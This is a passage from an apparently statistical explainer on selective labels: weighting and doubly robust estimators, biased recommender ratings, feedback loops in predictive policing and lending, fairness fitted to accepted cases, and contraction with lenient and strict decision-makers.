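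Another is self-normalisation, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of applicants. Suppose a lender intends to accept 30% of 1,000 applicants, happens to accept 320, and sees 80 of them default. Dividing by 0.3 turns the 80 defaults into 267, or 27% of applicants. But the same weighting makes the 320 loans stand for 1,067 people, so self-normalisation divides 267 by 1,067 and gives 25%, the default rate among the loans. Self-normalisation introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the data grow, but it can never estimate more defaults than applicants.

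### Combining weights with a prediction

A lender could also ignore the weights, predict everyone's chance of default with a model m(X), and average the predictions. That is right only if m is right, whereas weighting is right only if e is right. In the 1990s James Robins and colleagues developed an estimator that uses both. It is the average, over all applicants, of

m(X) + (D / e(X)) × (Y − m(X))

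The lender starts with the prediction for every applicant. For accepted applicants, it also knows the prediction's error and adds that error, weighted to represent the rejected applicants. For a rejected applicant, D is 0, so the missing Y isn't needed.

Suppose the true acceptance probability for some features is p and the true default rate is μ. If labels are missing at random, the formula averages m + (p/e)(μ − m), which differs from μ by

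(p/e − 1) × (μ − m)

The first bracket is zero if the acceptance model is right, and the second is zero if the default model is right. Only one of the two models needs to be right, so statisticians call the estimator doubly robust.

The example of the lender with 1,000 steady and 1,000 unsteady applicants illustrates this. The lender accepts 90% of the steady applicants, and 45 of those 900 loans default. It accepts 30% of the unsteady applicants, and 75 of those 300 loans default. At these rates, 300 of the 2,000 applicants would default if all received loans. A crude default model would give every applicant the 10% default rate seen across all the loans, and a crude acceptance model would give every applicant the average acceptance rate of 60%.

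| Default model | Acceptance model | Estimated defaults among 2,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 300 |
| 10% for everyone | Right | 200 − 50 + 150 = 300 |
| Right | 60% for everyone | 300 + 0 + 0 = 300 |
| 10% for everyone | 60% for everyone | 200 − 75 + 75 = 200 |

When both models are wrong, the estimate is no better than either method alone would have given. In 2007, Joseph Kang and Joseph Schafer started an argument among statisticians by showing that the estimator could do worse than an ordinary regression when both models were slightly wrong. In a reply titled *Comment*, Tsiatis and Davidian (2007) wrote that double robustness "still engenders some confusion and disagreement", and repeated a colleague's division of the field into a school that models the data and a school that weights it.

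The estimator's error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it is small when both models are nearly right. If the acceptance probabilities are off by a tenth and the default rates by two percentage points, the combined error is about 0.2 points. The estimator also varies less than plain weighting, because the weights multiply the prediction errors instead of the outcomes. In the group with 1% acceptance, a model that correctly predicts a 40% risk cuts the typical error from 63 defaults to 49.

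Double robustness doesn't help when the loan officer uses private information. A default model trained on the officer's borrowers predicts a default rate of 16%, and the acceptance model predicts an acceptance rate of 50%. The estimate is 160 + (80 − 80)/0.5 = 160 defaults. Both models fit the records perfectly, but the estimated default rate is still nine points too low.

### Songs that people chose to rate

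Recommender systems have the same problem on a much larger scale. A music service wants to predict how a user would rate every song, but it has ratings only for the songs the user chose to rate. Here "accepted" means rated, and the outcome is the number of stars.

Yahoo's internet radio service, LaunchCast, let researchers compare chosen songs with random ones. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2007) describes a study of LaunchCast users in August and September 2006. Each user rated ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each. The researchers mostly analysed the 5,400 users who had already rated at least ten of the 1,000 songs through normal use of the service.

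The chosen songs had several times as many four- and five-star ratings as the random ones. Users didn't seem to be grading more harshly in the study, since about 1,700 ratings covered a song that the same user had already rated, and the two usually agreed. By comparing the two sets, the researchers estimated the chance that a user had rated a song:

| User's opinion of the song | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
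|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user had rated it | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 22.5% |

In a survey, however, 78% of users said they "very often" rated songs they hated, while 37% said the same of songs they felt neutral about. The survey and the earlier finding can both be true, because LaunchCast adjusted its playlists to each user's ratings, so users seldom heard songs they hated.

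The researchers then trained a model that grouped users with similar tastes on about 218,000 chosen ratings and tested it on 50,000 random ones. When the model treated missing ratings as missing at random, its predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average. A version that included the probabilities in the table was off by 0.71. Those probabilities came from the random ratings of 400 users kept out of the experiment. When the model could revise the probabilities during training, its error was smaller than 1.21 but much larger than 0.71, apparently because it converged on a solution in which almost every missing rating was two stars.

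### Training with weighted ratings

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied inverse probability weights to this problem in *Recommendations as Treatments*. To show how misleading an ordinary test could be, they first filled in a complete table of film ratings, then revealed 5% of it, with a one-star rating 1/64 as likely to appear as a four- or five-star one. Two sets of predictions had the same number of mistakes and were otherwise perfect. One gave five stars to some one-star films, and the other gave five stars to some four-star films, a much smaller error.

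| | True average error | Ordinary test | Weighted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on one-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Mistakes on four-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The ordinary test gave the worse predictions a much better score, because very few of the revealed ratings were for one-star films.

The researchers then used weights to train a matrix factorisation model, which gives each user and each item a short list of numbers and predicts a high rating when the two lists match. They tested it on two sets of real ratings, the LaunchCast data and ratings from a mock online shop. In the shop, 290 people looked for the coat they would most like to buy, then each rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. For both datasets, the researchers trained the model on ratings of the chosen items and tested it on ratings of the random ones.

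| | Songs, average error | Songs, squared error | Coats, average error | Coats, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 1.154 | 1.891 | 0.920 | 1.202 |
| With weights | 0.810 | 0.989 | 0.860 | 1.093 |

Weighting cut the squared error by 48% for songs and by 9% for coats. The two sets of weights came from different kinds of information. For coats, Schnabel and colleagues predicted which coats a person would rate from recorded features, such as the shopper's age and the coat's colour, which assumes that ratings are missing at random. For songs, they let the probability depend on the rating itself, using Bayes' rule:

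P(rated | r stars) = P(r stars | rated) × P(rated) / P(r stars)

The last term is the share of all songs, rated or not, that users would give r stars, and it can't be estimated from chosen ratings alone, however many there are. The researchers estimated it from 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700 of them, and tested on the rest. The experiment with the larger gain, the one on songs, therefore also used a small random sample. The experiments also differ in size and in how people chose, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the sample.

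The weights didn't have to be exact. In the film data, the researchers estimated them from smaller and smaller random samples, and the weighted tests never did worse than the ordinary one. Estimated weights sometimes worked better than the true probabilities because they reflect how many ratings actually appeared rather than how many were expected, which is also why self-normalisation helps.

### Learning from a system's own log

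A website that picks advertisements by computer does not need to estimate the weights, because it can record the probability with which it chose each advertisement. No private information affects the choice, since the computer uses only the recorded features and a random number. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, studied how to train a new system on such a log.

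Each log entry contains the situation, the choice, the result and p, the old system's probability of making that choice. Weighting each result by the new system's probability of making the same choice, divided by p, gives an estimate of how the new system would have done. If the old system showed an advertisement to 10% of visitors and the new one would show it to 50%, each recorded showing counts five times.

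Training searches a huge number of possible systems for the one with the best estimate. One difficulty is that a system that would never have made any of the recorded choices gives every result a weight of zero. If results are losses and zero is the best possible loss, that system looks perfect. Rescaling losses to run from −1 to 0 avoids this, because zero is then the worst score.

The search also favours systems whose estimates are good by luck, and luck matters most for systems very unlike the old one, because their weights are the most uneven. So the researchers clip the weights and add a penalty for uncertainty. The program minimises

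estimated loss + λ × √(variance of the weighted losses / n)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

They tested this on four datasets in which each item needed several yes-or-no labels. A weak model trained on 5% of the data produced the log by sampling labels from its own probabilities. The new system received the number of labels each guess got wrong, but not which ones. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per item.

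| Collection | System that made the log | Clipped weights | Clipped weights and penalty | Trained on the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 | 0.659 |
| Yeast | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 | 2.822 |
| TMC | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 | 1.189 |
| LYRL | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.222 |

Most of the gain came from the weights. The penalty helped every time, but it made a big difference only for TMC. Learning from the log still performed far worse than learning from the correct labels.

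The method also requires the old system to have made its choices partly at random. When Swaminathan and Joachims made those choices more and more predictable, the new system eventually could only reproduce the old system's best guesses. A lender with a fixed cutoff has this problem from the start, because it has no record of a loan to anyone below the cutoff.

Companies that train language models now choose which labels to leave missing. Correct answers from experts cost more than asking people which of two AI-written answers is better. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, treat this choice as a missing-data problem. Each item randomly gets an expert's answer, a preference or nothing, with probabilities that the researcher sets based on the item's recorded features, so the labels are missing at random by design. They choose the probabilities to make a doubly robust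 estimate as precise as the budget allows. They find that some expert answers are always necessary, while preferences are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price.

### Testing a model on people with no outcomes at all

A lender that wants to expand into a new town has application forms from there but no loans. Ulichney and Coston combine two corrections for this case, one for the missing labels in the old data and one for the different mix of people in the new town.

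Suppose the new town has three applicants without a steady job for every one with, while the old town had equal numbers. The share without steady jobs rises from 50% to 75%, so each of their loans counts 1.5 times as much, and each loan to someone with a steady job counts half as much. Multiplying by the earlier weights gives 1.5/0.3 = 5 and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The 75 defaults among people without steady jobs then count as 375, and the 45 among people with them count as 25. That makes 400 in 2,000, so the predicted default rate is 20% in the new town, compared with 15% in the old one. This assumes that people with the same recorded features default at the same rate in both towns. The full method adds an outcome model, as in the doubly robust formula.

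Ulichney and Coston tried it on records from American intensive care units. They trained a model on one hospital and treated three others, with different patients, as new locations. They simulated the outcomes so they knew the true values, and made older patients both sicker and less likely to have a label. Their estimate had the least bias at all three new hospitals. Correcting for only the missing labels or only the mix of patients gave biased results, although at one hospital the total errors were too uncertain to rank the methods. On real laboratory results the methods often disagreed, and the researchers couldn't tell which was right because some patients had never been tested.

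They also added an unrecorded variable that affected both the outcome and whether it was observed. Every method became more biased as that variable's effect grew stronger, though theirs performed best while the effect was weak.

### Hidden reasons for rating

Recent work on recommender systems has focused on such unrecorded causes. A user's salary, for instance, may affect both which products they look at and how they rate them.

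*Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) returns to Heckman's model, with one equation for whether a user rates an item and another for how much they like it. It replaces Heckman's weighted sums with learned functions. When ratings are yes or no, the probabilities have no simple formula, so the method approximates them with random draws.

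Zhang and colleagues present this as a way to remove the bias without random ratings, but both equations use the same features, so there is no instrument. For yes-or-no ratings, the records show only how likely each kind of user is to rate each kind of item and what share of those ratings are positive. A flexible enough function can match both for any correlation ρ between the unexplained parts of the two equations. The loan officer's records had the same problem, since they were equally consistent with a true default rate of 16%, 25% or 35%.

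Another approach is to assume a limit on the effect of the hidden causes and train for the worst case within it. An earlier method of this kind, the Robust Deconfounder, assumes that the true odds of a rating are within a factor Γ of the odds estimated from the recorded features. For the loan officer, the estimated acceptance probability is 50%, so the estimated odds are 1. The true odds were 4 for applicants who made a good impression and 1/4 for the rest, so Γ has to be at least 4. With Γ = 4, each loan's weight could be anywhere from 1.25 to 5, and the 80 defaults could stand for 100 to 400 of the 1,000 applicants.

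Li (2026) argues in *PUID* that a single Γ is too loose for users with detailed profiles and too tight for users with sparse ones. The method sets a separate limit for each pair of user and item, based on how well the recorded features predict whether the user rates the item. Li assumes that hidden causes matter little when the features predict this well, and reports better results than earlier methods on three real data sets.

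This assumption can fail in lending. If a lender approves loans by coin toss, its decisions are unpredictable but use no private information. If a lender applies a strict cutoff but approves one in a hundred low scorers, its decisions are almost perfectly predictable, even though those exceptions are the loans that depended most on what the officer knew.

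## From 2016: feedback loops in policing and lending

The methods so far try to correct a fixed set of records for the policy that produced it. But many lenders and police forces retrain their models on the results of the models' decisions, so a mistake in one version affects what the next version can learn.

If a lender approves someone who goes on to default, it records the default and trains its next model on it. If it rejects someone who would have repaid, it has no repayment to record. As *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) points out, the lender can't distinguish that person from someone it was right to reject, because it sees neither outcome. It therefore finds and corrects mistaken approvals but not mistaken rejections.

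### One retraining cycle

Suppose a lender sorts its applicants into four types and starts with 50 loans to each. It then approves applicants of any type whose recorded default rate is below 20%. Each year, a thousand people of each type apply, and the lender recalculates the rates at year's end.

| Type | True default rate | Defaults in the first 50 loans | Year 1 decision | Defaults in year 1 | Recorded rate after year 1 | Year 2 decision |
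|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 3 (6%) | Accept | 60 | 6% | Accept |
| B | 12% | 6 (12%) | Accept | 120 | 12% | Accept |
| C | 18% | 11 (22%) | Reject | No loans | 22% | Reject |
| D | 30% | 8 (16%) | Accept | 300 | 29% | Reject |

By chance, the first loans made type C look worse than it is and type D look better. The lender discovers the mistake about type D after one year of lending. The mistake about type C is smaller, but it is permanent because the lender makes no more loans to type C. This kind of bad luck is common, since a type with a true rate of 18% will show a rate of 20% or more in 50 loans about 41% of the time.

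The lender's own figures look good. In year 1 it expected 340 defaults on 3,000 loans and got 480, a rate of 16%. In year 2 it expects 180 on 2,000 loans and gets about 180, a rate of 9%. But it turns away 820 type C applicants a year who would repay. The lender would know within a year if type B became riskier, but it would not notice if type C became the safest of the four.

A model that fits a smooth curve across types could escape the feedback loop, since good results from type B might lower its prediction for type C. But this requires guessing the shape of the curve beyond the data, as with the fixed cutoff in the first section, and that region can be large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) reports that Lending Club received 390,644 applications in 2012 and made 53,367 loans. None went to the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660 or the 23,097 with no standard score, so just over half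 of the applicants were in groups with no repayment records.

Rejection can also help make a prediction come true. *Algorithmic Censoring* describes a consumer whose lack of credit history leads a model to predict a low chance of repayment. The lender refuses the loan, so the consumer can't build the credit history that would help the next application.

### Drug patrols in Oakland

Police forces have this problem with places instead of people, because a patrol can discover crime only where it goes. Some forces use software that predicts where crime will happen, based on records of past crime. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated one such program, PredPol, in Oakland, California. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes that simulation and builds on it.

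PredPol uses a method from earthquake research. Each area has a background rate of crime, and every recorded crime raises the area's predicted rate for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. The program uses only the counts of recorded crimes, with no information about who lives in an area. Police then go to the areas with the highest predictions, and the crimes they find there are added to the data.

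Lum and Isaac ran the program on Oakland's records of past drug crime. For comparison, they estimated where drug crime was really happening by using public health data to build a synthetic population of likely drug users. When they added to the records the crimes that extra patrols would have discovered, the predictions moved far from that estimate, and the program kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods.

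### Two districts and an urn

To show why this happens, Ensign and colleagues modelled the software as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in A and black balls for those in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn. The officer therefore patrols each district in proportion to its recorded crime, which in turn depends on where the officer has patrolled.

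Suppose first that the districts have the same crime rate, so a fair system would split the patrols equally. Instead, the share of patrols going to A settles at a random level that depends only on the starting balls and on luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black, the share usually settles between 50% and 70%. The officer never learns that the crime rates are the same, because more patrols in a district lead to more crimes found there, which seems to justify the patrols.

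Now suppose that a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If x is the share of red balls, the chance that the next new ball is red is

10x / (10x + 11(1 − x))

At x = 50% this is 47.6%, and at x = 20% it is 18.5%. The new records always contain a smaller share of red than the old ones, so x keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues show that x falls to zero, so in the long run B gets every patrol, although A has nearly as much crime.

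This drift can be very slow, however. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, A's share falls to 40% only after the officer has found about 14,000 crimes, which would take about 370 years at one patrol a day. The drift is faster if old crimes count for less, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by removing each ball with a probability of 1% per round. The urn then stays small, so each new ball changes the proportions more.

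They ran this version on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data for 1,000 simulated days. They compared the neighbourhood that had the most recorded drug crime first to the one that had the second most, and then to one picked at random. The recorded incidents set the number of balls in the urn at the start, and the estimates of drug use set the rate at which patrols found crime. The figures for mixed data in the table come from solving the urn's equations with those rates.

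| Share belonging to the top neighbourhood | Compared with second place | Compared with a random one |
|---|---|---|
| Past police records | 62% (609 of 988) | 99% (609 of 616) |
| Estimated drug use | 57% | 61% |
| Patrols in the long run, learning only from crime that patrols discover | 100% | 100% |
| Patrols in the long run, learning equally from discovered and reported crime | 60% | 66% |

### Discarding the expected discoveries

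An officer who spends 90% of patrols in A will record nine times as many crimes there as in B, even if the districts are identical. To correct for this, Ensign and colleagues discard 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. In their urn model, an officer who finds a crime draws a second ball and adds a ball for the crime only if the second differs in colour from the first.

If the two rates are λ_A and λ_B, the chance of adding a red ball on a given day becomes x × λ_A × (1 − x), and the chance of adding a black one becomes (1 − x) × λ_B × x. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so red and black balls are added in the ratio λ_A to λ_B. With rates of 10% and 11%, A's share settles at 10/21, or 47.6%, whatever its starting value. This method is inverse probability weighting again, except that Ensign and colleagues drop some records instead of giving them smaller weights.

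A police force can apply the repair without changing the software, by filtering the records it feeds in. Ensign and colleagues tested this on PredPol, training it each day on the previous 180 days of Oakland data, and simulated a year 300 times. Without the filter, the share of patrols sent to the top neighbourhood varied greatly from run to run and didn't settle at the right figure. With the filter, the share fluctuated around the right figure, though the predictions were still noisy.

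The repair requires overlap, so every district must get some patrols. Ensign and colleagues ensured this by choosing each day's district at random, with probability proportional to its prediction. A force that always patrols the highest-ranked areas can't use the repair.

### Crimes that victims report

The simulations are somewhat persuasive as a warning about drug enforcement, because patrols find most drug offences themselves. A defender of the software can reply that burglary and car theft are different, since victims report them wherever officers are. The table supports part of that reply, because giving half the weight to reported crime reduces the error from 43 percentage points to 3 in the first comparison and from 39 to 5 in the second.

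Ensign and colleagues got that improvement by assuming that people report crime at its true rate in every district. They acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and by type of crime, and warn that their repair might not work if that assumption fails. If residents of one district distrust the police and rarely call them, the reports are themselves selective labels, and removing the bias caused by patrols does not remove the bias in reporting.

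Lum and Isaac's benchmark may also be a poor comparison because it counts likely drug users, who may not buy or use drugs where the police would find them. The urn model leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, a heavily patrolled district will produce fewer discoveries, which would weaken the feedback loop.

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Matthew Valasik and two of PredPol's developers, Jeffrey Brantingham and George Mohler, compared arrests from trials in Los Angeles that had randomly assigned days to the program's predictions or to those of police analysts. They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of the arrests. This is evidence that the program was no worse than the analysts, but the analysts also worked from police records, so the two could share a bias. Arrests also can't show where crime went unrecorded.

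### A bank that seems to improve

*The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025) simulates the loop in lending with three sets of customers whose outcomes are known: credit card holders in Taiwan, borrowers from the Chinese platform PaiPaiDai, and Lending Club's borrowers. The simulated bank first trains a model on a random sample of 6,000 to 60,000 customers. In each later round, it draws a new random sample of applicants, adds those its model predicts will repay to the training data, and retrains. An "oracle" model gets the outcomes of everyone in each sample, including those the bank rejected.

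The oracle's results stayed about the same from round to round. The bank's model became slightly less accurate in almost every case, but its precision held steady or rose a little, and its recall rose well above the oracle's. The paper counts applicants the model expects to repay as positives, so precision is the share of accepted applicants who repay, and recall is the share of future repayers the model accepts. A bank that tracked these two measures would conclude that its model was improving.

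Recall rises only because of which customers are counted. Scarone and Baeza-Yates attribute the rise to the cases that enter the file, which implies that they scored each model on the customers the bank had accumulated. Suppose the first 1,000 customers include 800 repayers and the model would accept 700 of them, a recall of 87.5%. Later rounds add 1,400 repayers, all accepted by the model, because the bank never records the repayers it rejects. Recall on the file is now 2,100 out of 2,200, or about 95%, although the model is no better at recognising repayers.

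The paper's tables don't fit its definitions, however. In the Taiwanese data, 22% of customers defaulted, and the tables list one model with 81% accuracy and 35% recall. A model that accepted only 35% of the repayers could be right about at most 49% of customers, so this recall must be the share of *defaulters* that the model caught. It is therefore somewhat unclear which group the rising curves describe.

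Another reason for caution about the Lending Club results is that the models were right 97% of the time, far more often than credit models usually are. Some of the features probably recorded what happened after the loan was made, such as payments received. That would also explain why accuracy didn't fall on these data when the model's threshold was set to maximise accuracy. *Hidden Tails* drops all such fields before using Lending Club's records.

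### Higher accuracy, worse screening

A year later, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, added reject inference to the cycle, so that the bank guesses the outcomes of the people it turned away. Accuracy rose and recall collapsed, the opposite of the earlier pattern. Recall seems to mean different things in the two papers. The 2026 paper treats the fall in recall as a loss of "rejection quality", the ability to screen out defaulters, so recall there must be the share of defaulters that the model catches.

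Accuracy can rise while this ability falls because most people repay. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants would default.

| | First model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters it rejects | 100 of 200 (50%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Repayers it rejects | 120 of 800 | 30 of 800 |
| Mistakes | 220 | 190 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 81% |

The later model makes fewer mistakes but approves 60 more defaulters. The bank is better off only if the 90 extra good customers earn it more than the 60 extra defaulters cost. A defaulter usually costs a lender several times what a good customer earns it, so the later model would probably lose money. A model that approved everyone would be 80% accurate but would not identify any defaulters.

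Bücker cites this result but diagnoses the problem differently, arguing much as Hand and Henley do that the lender's data don't identify the bias that reject inference tries to correct. Both diagnoses can be true, because if the data don't identify the bias, each retraining builds on a guess that can't be checked against the lender's records.

Scarone and Baeza-Yates then had the bank approve a small fraction of the applicants its model rejected and record the outcomes. This exploration improved rejection quality, but accuracy was highest without it. Across two kinds of model and the same three sources of data, approving 2% to 5% of the rejected applicants was enough to measure how severe the loop was, at almost no cost.

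So few loans can be enough because the bank only has to test one number, the predicted default rate. Suppose it rejects 5,000 applicants for whom its model predicts a 16% default rate, and the true rate is 34%, as it was among the people the loan officer turned down. If the bank approves 2% of them, it makes 100 loans and expects 16 defaults, give or take about seven, but gets around 34. That difference is large enough to reveal the error, although 100 loans are far too few to train a new model on the rejected applicants.

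The EU AI Act counts credit scoring as a high-risk use. It requires high-risk systems that keep learning after release to be designed to minimise the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs. This requirement was originally due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators have moved to postpone it to December 2027.

### Fairness fitted to the accepted

Some lenders and researchers adjust models to treat groups equally. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to. They usually meet it by choosing a separate cutoff for each group so that the model wrongly rejects the same share of repayers in each. But the lender can only count repayers among the people it accepted.

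Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, showed that a model can pass this test on the accepted cases and still be unfair to applicants as a whole, even when labels are missing at random. Suppose 1,000 future repayers apply from each of two groups, and half of each group have high scores and half low. The old lender accepted everyone in group A, but in group B it accepted all the high scorers and only a fifth of the low scorers. The new lender wants to reject 10% of the repayers in each group, chosen at random from the low scorers.

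| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers on file with high scores | 500 | 500 |
| Repayers on file with low scores | 500 | 100 |
| Rejected by a rule that turns away 10% of those on file | 100 | 60 |
| Share of low scorers this rule rejects | 20% | 60% |
| Repayers it rejects among all 1,000 applicants | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |

Because the old lender was strict towards group B, the B repayers on file look unusually good. A cutoff that approves 90% of them is too high to approve 90% of all B repayers who apply. Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt", and prove that under certain conditions the remaining unfairness harms the same group that the old policy harmed. In their simulated loan applications, every cutoff fitted to the accepted cases was harsher on the disadvantaged group than it needed to be.

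If the lender kept its rejected applications, it can correct the rule by weighting its data. It counts each of the 100 low-scoring B repayers on file five times, which restores the original 500. The lender then rejects 20% of low scorers in both groups. Kallus and Zhou's version of this correction assumes that labels are missing at random.

### Stop and frisk

Kallus and Zhou tested the effect on records of New York's stop, question and frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. A search shows whether someone is carrying a weapon, but nobody knows whether the people who weren't searched were carrying one. The researchers trained a model to predict who was unarmed and adjusted it so that it wrongly targeted 11% of the unarmed people stopped in each racial group. They then weighted the records to match the population of each police precinct.

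| Group | Unarmed people wrongly targeted, among those stopped | Estimate for the whole city |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

A stricter adjustment, which also equalised the share of armed people the model missed, narrowed the differences but did not remove them. The model wrongly targeted 14% of unarmed people in every group among those stopped, but between 15% and 22% across the city, depending on the group.

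The estimates for the city use weights that correct for race and precinct. Kallus and Zhou make the strong assumption that everything else in the records is distributed the same way among residents as among people whom officers stopped. But the records include the officers' reasons for suspicion, which presumably would not apply to most residents. The differences between groups are therefore better evidence that the adjustment fails to carry over to the city than of how large the failure is.

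### Keeping decisions fair over time

The problem gets harder when a lender checks fairness in every round of a feedback loop. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows that equal results among accepted applicants do not guarantee equal results among all applicants. Equality of opportunity compares approval rates among people who would repay, so it cannot be checked on accepted applicants alone, whose approval rate is 100% by definition.

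The lender could use a model to fill in the missing outcomes and measure the difference between groups on the completed data. Write r for a group's rejection rate and ε for the model's average error on the people rejected, meaning its predicted default rate minus the true one. With two groups, labelled 1 and 0, the measured difference in default rates is

true difference + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

Suppose the lender rejects 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, and the model understates the default rate of the rejected by 10 percentage points in group 1 and 5 in group 0. The term in brackets is −4 + 1 = −3 points, so a true difference of 3 points would be measured as zero. A program that learns to shrink the measured difference may therefore exploit the model's errors without making anyone's treatment fairer.

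The paper's remedy is to limit both parts. If the measured difference and the term in brackets are each at most 1 point, the true difference is at most 2 points. Nobody can observe the error on rejected applicants, so the method estimates it from people whom any earlier policy accepted, giving more weight to those who resemble the rejected applicants. The weights are less extreme if earlier policies accepted a wide range of people, so the learning algorithm rewards some exploration. In partly simulated environments, the algorithm did about as well as one that could see every outcome. Like the other weighting methods, it assumes that the decisions used no private information.

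Lending decisions can also change applicants' credit scores. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) simulates 500,000 applicants with scores drawn from real distributions for Black and white Americans. An applicant's score changes by an amount that depends on whether they were rejected, repaid a loan or defaulted, and the next round of decisions starts from the new scores. If loans raise scores more on average than rejections do, a group that the lender rejects more often will fall further behind, and its lower scores will seem to justify the rejections.

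## From 2017: comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

Most lenders employ several loan officers, and some are stricter than others. If the lender assigns applicants to officers at random, the lenient officers' loans show whether some of the people a strict officer would refuse repay. This works even if officers use private information, because each officer sees the same mix of applicants. In Heckman's terms, the officer is an instrument, like the month in which the lender ran short of money.

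The loan officer in the first section met 1,000 applicants with identical files and accepted 80% of those who made a good impression and 20% of the rest. Suppose a second, more lenient officer meets another 1,000 applicants with the same files. Half of them again make a good impression, and this officer accepts 90% of that half and 60% of the rest.

| | Strict officer | Lenient officer |
|---|---|---|
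| Accepted, good impression | 400 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Accepted, poor impression | 100 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| All accepted | 500 | 750 |
| Accepted and defaulted | 80 | 165 |
| Defaults as a share of loans | 16% | 22% |
| Defaults as a share of applicants | 8% | 16.5% |

The lender didn't record the impressions, so it sees only the last four rows. It can still tell that the labels aren't missing at random by comparing the two officers, though one officer's records wouldn't be enough to show this. If they were missing at random, both officers' borrowers would default at the same rate, because the borrowers' files are identical. The rates differ, so the officers must be acting on something outside the file that predicts default.

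### Contraction

In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced contraction, a way to compare a model with human decision-makers without guessing missing outcomes. Johnson (2018), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, says the method needs several decision-makers, with a record of who decided which case, and random assignment of cases to them.

To find out how a model would do if it accepted a share r of applicants, the lender takes these steps:

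1. It finds the officer with the highest acceptance rate and takes all n applicants whom that officer saw.
2. It keeps the ones the officer accepted, a in number, because it knows their outcomes.
3. It sorts these borrowers by the model's predicted risk and removes the riskiest a − rn of them, which leaves rn.
4. It counts the defaults among those who remain and divides by n.

The result can be compared with the record of any officer who accepts a share r of applicants. The strict officer accepts 50%, so the lender sets r to 50%, removes 250 of the lenient officer's 750 borrowers and keeps 500. If the model ranks people well enough that the 250 removed include 100 of the 165 defaulters, 65 defaults remain. That is 6.5% of applicants, so the model does better than the strict officer, whose figure is 8%.

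If the files are identical, however, the model can only remove borrowers at random. This would remove about 55 defaulters and leave 110, or 11%. The strict officer, who meets the applicants in person, does better than a model that uses only their files.

Contraction can't evaluate a model that approves a larger share of applicants than the most lenient officer. At r = 80%, the third step would have to add 50 people to the 750, and the lender has no outcomes for anyone it could add. D'Amour encountered the same asymmetry in microlending, except that there the typical officer set the limit. The estimate also uses only one officer's cases. In a bank with 40 equally busy officers, that is a fortieth of the files, so in practice it makes sense to pool the cases of several lenient officers.

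### How far wrong contraction can be

The 500 borrowers left at the end are not quite the 500 the model would have chosen on its own. It would pick the safest half of all 1,000 applicants, which may include some whom the lenient officer refused.

Suppose there are 60 such people. Contraction replaces them with the next 60 borrowers on the model's list. If 9 of these substitutes defaulted, 56 of the 65 recorded defaults came from the model's own choices. The 60 refused applicants could have added between 0 and 60 more, so the model's true figure lies between 5.6% and 11.6%. The model would still beat the strict officer unless more than 24 of the 60 had defaulted.

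In general, if the model would accept k people whom the lenient officer refused, the estimate can be off by at most k/n in either direction. The lender can count k, because it has the model's score for every applicant. Since k can't exceed the number of refusals, the error can't exceed five percentage points when the lenient officer accepts 95% of applicants.

When the lenient officer has useful private information, contraction underestimates the model's defaults. A model that accepted 500 of the identical applicants at random would get 125 defaults, but contraction estimates 110. The estimate is too low because the lenient officer had already refused 85 future defaulters, and contraction credits the model with those refusals. Contraction exactly measures a combined policy, in which the lenient officer refuses some applicants first and the model then refuses more.

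Lakkaraju and colleagues tried contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. Chen and colleagues, who class contraction as a heuristic, report that Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi (2022) extended it to immigration detention in the United States, where detainees end up, more or less by chance, in prisons with different release rates. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues have since worked to give this sort of evaluation a firmer statistical basis, and D'Amour credits them with clarifying and improving the heuristics in use.

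### Bail in New York City

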